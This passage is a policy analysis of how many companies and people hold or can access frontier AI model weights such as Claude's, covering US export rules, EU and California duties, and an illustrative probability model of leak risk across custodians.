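The rule also came close to a licensing system for companies that store model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries could store covered weights outside the most restricted countries. Their data centres had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. Turkey was not on the list, so Akbank could not have stored such a model itself, and AWS could have installed one at the bank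 only if the site met the standards.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The law firm Pillsbury later warned that the rule was still legally in effect, which left companies to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. BIS formally removed the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Accounts of the rule often date its withdrawal to the May 2025 announcement instead.

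### What governs a model installed abroad

The November rule replaced the diffusion rule with controls on chips and on whom a data centre serves. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs authorisation if it uses covered American chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

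This does bind hosts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, with no exception for American-owned data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already in place can need authorisation if their use changes. Indirect service counts too, according to Holland & Knight. If a foreign data centre rents machines to a Singaporean company that supplies a model to a Chinese one, that computing may count towards the limit.

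Sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now requires a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports to BIS every month. This matters for Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company considering running Claude on its own premises. If AWS counts as the recipient of its own racks, the exception should cover them. If Petrobras is the recipient, AWS may need a licence for the chips, though not for Claude's weights.

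BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was a service its rules didn't cover. It supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed it.

The government can also restrict specific models by writing to the company that makes them. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

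Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the order was lawful. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as exporting it, but only if the sharing releases the technology. Fable's users get answers to their prompts but never see its weights or code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from a finished program, yet giving a foreigner the program inside the US is not treated as an export.

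Those doubts help an API customer much more than a foreign company that runs Claude on its own premises. The essay accepts that access to weights probably is a release, and installing them on a server in Istanbul also means physically sending them abroad. Commerce would have a stronger legal case against that installation than it had against foreign users in June. No entry on the control list now requires a licence to send a closed model's weights to Turkey, but Commerce could impose that requirement immediately by letter.

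The June controls ended in a way that resembled licensing. Before lifting them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group of "trusted partners" once he was satisfied that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

### Who ends up without a duty

| Party | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
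| Developer of a closed frontier model | Protect the model, report serious incidents | Publish a framework, report critical incidents | No listed control on weights; must obey a letter |
| Host that never modifies the model | Probably none as a model provider | None | May need a licence for its chips |
| Fine-tuner below one third | None as a model provider | Almost certainly none | Same as the developer if it sends weights abroad |
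| Military or intelligence user | Exempt | None | Usually none inside the US |

The fine-tuner in the third row can have other duties in Europe. If it builds its variant into a product, it may count as the provider of an AI system and face separate rules for uses such as hiring. Those rules cover the product's effects on people and would not require the company to protect the weights.

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to a military and to European businesses still has its duties as a provider, but a defence ministry that retrains its own copy for weapons work takes on no such duties. None of the AI laws discussed here adds to the laboratory's own rules for guarding o3 at Los Alamos.

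### Contracts or licences for custodians

The case for leaving security to contracts is that the parties already have good reasons to protect the model. Anthropic could lose much of its business if Claude's weights leaked, and it can change its security requirements for Amazon much faster than an agency can change a regulation. Regulators also find it hard to decide which models to regulate. When BIS issued its control on model weights, it believed that no existing model met the threshold.

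Industry groups had broader objections to the diffusion rule. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council warned that the rule could fragment supply chains, and Ned Finkle of Nvidia argued that it would do nothing for American security. Both were talking mainly about chips, which Nvidia wants to sell in large numbers. A licence for storing frontier weights would affect far fewer sites. The June order is a better argument against licensing, because it showed how quickly an agency with this power can cut off everyone over a problem it has not explained.

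The argument for licensing is that a stolen model can harm people outside the contract meant to protect it, such as patients and staff at a hospital that thieves use the model to attack. A developer deciding whether to install a model in a risky building weighs the sale against its own potential losses, and if it refuses, a competitor may accept the customer. A licensing agency could hold both companies to the same minimum security standard. It could also inspect a site without relying on the host's goodwill, and refuse permission before the machines arrive, which is much easier than getting them back from a foreign government.

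The US government has already designed most of the tools, and an agency could apply them to model weights. The diffusion rule included security standards for sites, and a draft rule that Commerce dropped in March 2026 would have required customers with medium-sized clusters to allow on-site inspections, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The November rule makes exporters collect evidence about a data centre's customers.

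Licensing seems most worthwhile for copies in customers' buildings abroad, where the developer's contract is weakest and the host government may be the threat. It would add less in the large American clouds, which already have experienced security teams and a lot to lose. A cheaper measure for both would be to require every custodian to tell the developer and a regulator within days if it suspects someone has copied the weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

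## How many parties hold a frontier model

Anthropic does not publish a list of the companies that store Claude's weights, which an agency would need in order to license them. It names the services that offer its models, but two services can run on the same company's machines, and one service can run in many buildings. The count also depends on what "hold" means. It could be one organisation under the narrowest definition, while the widest includes every company that uses Claude.

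### Five ways of holding a model

It helps to count five groups separately:

- Organisations that can read the weights. They could produce an unencrypted copy if their management decided to, and then retrain it, run it in secret or pass it on.
- Custodians of sealed weights. They have an encrypted copy on machines they own or house, but someone else controls the key.
- Organisations that can retrain the model through a fine-tuning service, without getting a copy.
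- Organisations with reduced safeguards, which get answers that the developer blocks for everyone else.
- Ordinary users, who send prompts and get whatever the safeguards let through.

Some organisations belong to several groups, so adding up all five totals would count them more than once. AWS, for example, hosts Claude and also got access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anyone who can read a model's weights can also retrain it without a fine-tuning service.

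### Who has a copy of Claude

The parties that hold Claude are easier to count than those that hold GPT, because Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed where each kind of model ran. The commercial models ran on Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Claude Gov, the national security version, ran on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

In the count below, a claim is "confirmed" if a company involved has stated it or said something that directly implies it, "likely" if it is the best explanation of the known facts, and "unknown" if nobody has published enough to tell.

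AWS and Google certainly have copies of Claude. AWS describes how developers deliver their models to it, and TechTarget reports that AWS also built Project Rainier, a cluster spread over several campuses, to train later versions of Claude. When customers use Claude in Google's cloud, their Fable data stay there, so the model must run there too.

It is less certain whether either company can read the weights. AWS controls the software on its Bedrock servers, so it could probably get a readable copy if it chose to. If Anthropic alone controlled the encryption keys and checked the software, AWS would store the weights without being able to read them. Neither company has said that Bedrock works that way.

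It is less clear whether Microsoft holds a copy of Claude's weights. Habryka, the main critic in the dispute over cloud insiders, took Claude's arrival on Microsoft's Foundry platform as a sign that the weights had gone to many Microsoft data centres. That was probably premature, since Claude on Foundry ran on Anthropic's infrastructure at launch. The February report gives weak evidence that this had not changed. Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to AWS, Google Cloud and its own service to check that its classifiers blocked the same things everywhere. It did not mention Azure, which would not have needed a separate test if it was passing requests to Anthropic. Microsoft may have received a copy since.

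Some services add no new holder. AWS (2026) describes Claude Platform on AWS as a service that Anthropic operates outside AWS's security boundary, so it runs on machines that Anthropic already uses.

The count for customers' own buildings has to rely on statements of interest. None of the three organisations that Amazon names should be able to read the weights.

| Party | Has a copy | Can read it |
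|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| AWS | Confirmed | Likely |
| Google | Confirmed | Likely |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown |
| US defence and intelligence agencies, counted as one | Unknown | Unknown |
| Akbank | Unknown | No, if the hardware works |
| Forlex | Unknown | No, if the hardware works |
| Petrobras | Unknown | No, if the hardware works |

Three organisations are confirmed to have a copy, and one of them is confirmed to be able to read it. If every likely and unknown entry is also counted, eight have a copy and five can read it. The true figures are probably near the bottom of the range. Anthropic, AWS and Google can probably all read the weights, Microsoft may be able to, and probably few or no customers have a sealed copy on their premises yet.

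These totals are for the Claude family, and the number of holders differs by model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one model because Anthropic (2026) calls them "two configurations" of it. A developer's most capable model can have fewer holders than its best-selling one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic does not plan to release. No customer or reseller needs a copy, so its only holders may be Anthropic and whoever owns the machines it runs on.

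A count for GPT would include more confirmed copies outside the cloud companies. Los Alamos has o3, and Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's weights through 2032. But o3 is an old model, so a list of GPT holders has to include the version each one holds. Otherwise, the newest model will look more widely held than it is.

### Who can retrain it, and who gets fewer safeguards

The best historical figure for retraining comes from OpenAI, which said in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning API since August 2023. Most of those models were probably experiments that nobody used for long, but OpenAI had to screen the training data for all of them. OpenAI is closing the service, so the number of organisations that can still retrain its models must be much smaller now.

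Anthropic has published no such number. Its February report says that fine-tuned variants, both customers' and its own, had limited and mostly small-scale use, and that the most capable base model for them was Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon opened to fine-tuning in 2024, but it was still the smallest current Claude model at the time. Anthropic filters the training data and tests the variants, except in a very few cases that it negotiates individually and considers especially low-risk. The only organisations able to retrain Opus or Fable may be those that can read the model's weights.

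Many more parties have access to a frontier model with reduced safeguards than hold a copy of one. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing by June 2026, and others have been able to apply since October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and that Claude models also ran without them in another company's evaluation environment. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names two more outside testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They probably had access with reduced safeguards too, though the document doesn't specify which safeguards applied to them.

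For biology, Anthropic has disclosed the number of users instead of the number of organisations. In February, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred people in total had other exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted these exemptions to individual employees at large organisations, so a company's approval no longer covers its whole staff.

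| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Can read the weights | 1 | 5 |
| Have only a sealed copy | 2 | 3 |
| Can retrain a Claude model through a service | A few | Several thousand |
| Have reduced safeguards | About 200 | About 700 |
| Ordinary users | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The low figure for sealed copies counts AWS and Google, assuming they cannot read the copies they hold. In the high case, AWS and Google can read their copies, so the only sealed copies are those held by the three possible on-premises customers.

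The high figure for retraining assumes that fine-tuning Claude became as popular as fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which is doubtful. The high figure for reduced safeguards includes the 200 Glasswing organisations and an assumed 200 more admitted by the October programme. It also includes 300 for the "few hundred" exempt users, assuming that each works for a different organisation, and a handful for the testers and the life sciences company. It excludes government agencies that use Claude Gov, because nobody publishes their number.

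### How many people that means

Licensing by organisation is convenient, but individual people steal files and misuse accounts. The life sciences company counts as one organisation but may have 10,000 users with fewer safeguards. Claude Gov could in principle have far more users. Anthropic said it would serve the model to as many authorised users as it had capacity for, without requiring classifiers, and noted that millions of people have the necessary US clearances.

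The largest group with reduced safeguards had them by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors used Claude without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. They worked for vendors that supply human feedback on the model's answers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's report, dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Only the vendors had vetted these contractors, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the stored conversations. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in them.

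Those 50,000 people could only send prompts. The vendor incident in April, when a few contractors obtained a key that worked for Mythos Preview, did not expose the weights either. Anthropic cut off the key within 90 minutes of learning about it, although Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks. Someone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model.

#### Staff who could get a copy

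There are only guesses about how many people have access to the weights themselves. Habryka and others he asked had assumed that Anthropic's security policy excluded 50 to 100 trusted insiders from the attackers it promised to stop. When Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky interpreted the exclusion more broadly, Habryka estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, including staff at the cloud companies. Karnofsky replied that the group would include more people inside Anthropic than outside it, and that he didn't think thousands of partner employees had authorised access.

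Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights, while Habryka was counting anyone who could get to a machine that processes them, whether or not the company allowed it. Later in the exchange, Habryka spoke of hundreds of outsiders with both the opportunity and a motive, but added that the number might be only tens.

A rough estimate can keep the two kinds of access apart:

| People | Low | High | Assumptions |
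|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff who can get the weights | 50 | 100 | Habryka's narrower guess |
| Host engineers who could change the software or release a key | 20 | 90 | 10 at each of two hosts; 30 at each of three |
| Site staff who can touch the machines | 200 | 2,400 | 20 in each of 10 buildings; 50 in each of 48 |
| Total | 270 | 2,590 | |

The estimate of the number of buildings starts from the five regions where AWS listed Fable 5 as active on July 1. The low case assumes one building per region and the same number of regions for Google. The high case assumes three buildings in each of five regions at AWS, Google and Microsoft, which makes 45, plus one for each possible on-premises customer. Government staff are missing from both columns.

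The high total falls within Habryka's range of 2,000 to 3,000, but both numbers are based on guesses, so the agreement is only weak support for either. Most of the uncertainty concerns guards, electricians and technicians, who can touch a server but may not know how to extract anything from it. Each new customer site would add more of them. On these assumptions, only 70 to 190 people could reach the weights through their ordinary work.

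Someone with permission to access a model's weights can't always take them alone. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. It also limits how fast the "multi-terabyte" files can leave sensitive systems over the network, though that does little to stop someone who can connect a portable drive to the machine.

### What the count implies about leaks

Suppose that n custodians each have a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, and that one custodian's luck has no effect on another's. Each of them gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

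1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Custodians | Yearly risk for each | Chance of at least one leak in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for any company that stores a frontier model. A developer can have ten times as many custodians at the same total risk if each one is ten times as secure. The risk also accumulates over time. Five custodians, each with a 1 per cent chance of a leak per year, have a 22 per cent chance of at least one leak over five years, though a five-year-old model is much less useful to a thief.

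With the count for Claude, uncertainty about p, the yearly risk at each custodian, affects the estimate more than uncertainty about n, the number of custodians. If each custodian has a risk of 1 per cent, the total yearly risk is 3.0 per cent for three custodians and 7.7 per cent for eight. With eight custodians, the total is 0.8 per cent if each has a risk of 0.1 per cent, and 34 per cent if each has a risk of 5 per cent.

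Each custodian is exposed to many kinds of weight theft. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that RAND's researchers found 40 distinct ones, from breaking into a building to compromising a supplier, and insisted that they were not theoretical. For one kind, Habryka guessed a 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think it worth trying to extract a competitor's weights within a year. That is about 2 per cent per company if the risk is independent and evenly spread. An attempt could fail, and Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve one, so the estimate is best read as one critic's opinion.

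The risk can also rise while the number of custodians stays the same. According to the blog post on the August risk report, Anthropic argues that as it checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's answers, people who want the model without safeguards have more reason to steal the weights. The company also expects its exposure to grow as it adds machines at providers whose security varies. Using a single value of p for every custodian is therefore a simplification.

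#### When one company runs many sites

The formula is inaccurate when one company runs many of the sites. Fifty AWS installations would use much of the same software, signed updates and hardware, so a flaw in one would probably exist in all of them.

Suppose that AWS has a 1 per cent chance each year of a company-wide failure that exposes every site, and that each of fifty sites has a separate local risk of 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one leak is

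1 − 0.99 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 5.8%

In this example, each site has a total risk of about 1.1 per cent. Treating the fifty sites as independent gives a combined risk of 42 per cent, which is far too high because it counts the same company-wide failure fifty times. Counting only local risks gives 4.9 per cent, which is too low. Closing 45 of the sites reduces the combined risk from 5.8 to 1.5 per cent, but no number of closures would bring it below 1 per cent while AWS still had a copy.

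Separate companies aren't fully independent either. Several may use the same Nvidia chips, so one hardware flaw could expose them all. A government that fails to get Claude's weights from one host can also try the next, and it would have learned something from the failed attempt.

### Why one readable copy can outweigh fifty sealed ones

A thief who steals a sealed copy must also open it. Suppose each of fifty sites has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing its sealed copy in a year, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of being able to open a stolen copy. If the same method opens either every copy or none, the risk of a usable leak that year is the 39.5 per cent chance of at least one theft multiplied by 1 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent. A single readable copy with the same 1 per cent chance of theft carries about two and a half times the risk of all fifty sealed copies combined.

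A thief who gets a readable copy of the model can also duplicate it, so others who want the model no longer have to steal it themselves. RAND describes the result of such a theft as "the nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model.

The advantage depends heavily on how hard the sealed copies are to open. A technician with long access to a running server, where the weights are decrypted, may have a much better than 1 per cent chance of opening a copy. If that chance were 20 per cent, the fifty sites would have a combined risk of about 8 per cent, and the single readable copy would be safer.

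For Claude, who controls the keys at AWS and Google matters more than whether Petrobras eventually installs a rack. If those two companies can read the weights, three organisations could already leak a usable copy, and a well-sealed customer site adds relatively little risk. If Anthropic alone can read them, each badly sealed site increases the risk of a leak much more.

### The numbers that would narrow the range

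Developers disclose little about how many parties hold their models. RAND has advised them to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed the advice without knowing that number. Anthropic's February report describes ten security controls but doesn't state how many people have access. According to the blog post, the company withheld caveats on six of the ten controls in the August version and did not say which six.

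Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a list of buildings or employees would help someone planning a theft or a bribe. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, told Habryka that the company applies the same level of protection wherever it deploys its models, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Publishing totals would reveal much less than publishing names. The most useful total is the number of outside companies that can decrypt the weights without the developer's agreement, because it would replace the range of one to five readers with a single figure. The second most useful is the number of people who can get a readable copy, split into the developer's staff and everyone else, with how many of them need a second person's approval. A developer could also publish how many buildings contain its weights but are controlled by neither it nor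 the cloud companies. That number may still be zero for Claude, and an annual figure would show how quickly on-premises sales were changing it.

Estimating p would take more than counting the parties that hold a model. An outside team could try to extract a dummy file from a sample of sites, with the hosts' permission, and publish the number of successful attempts without naming the sites. A few dozen attempts couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, but they could show whether the risk at the weakest sites was much higher than that.
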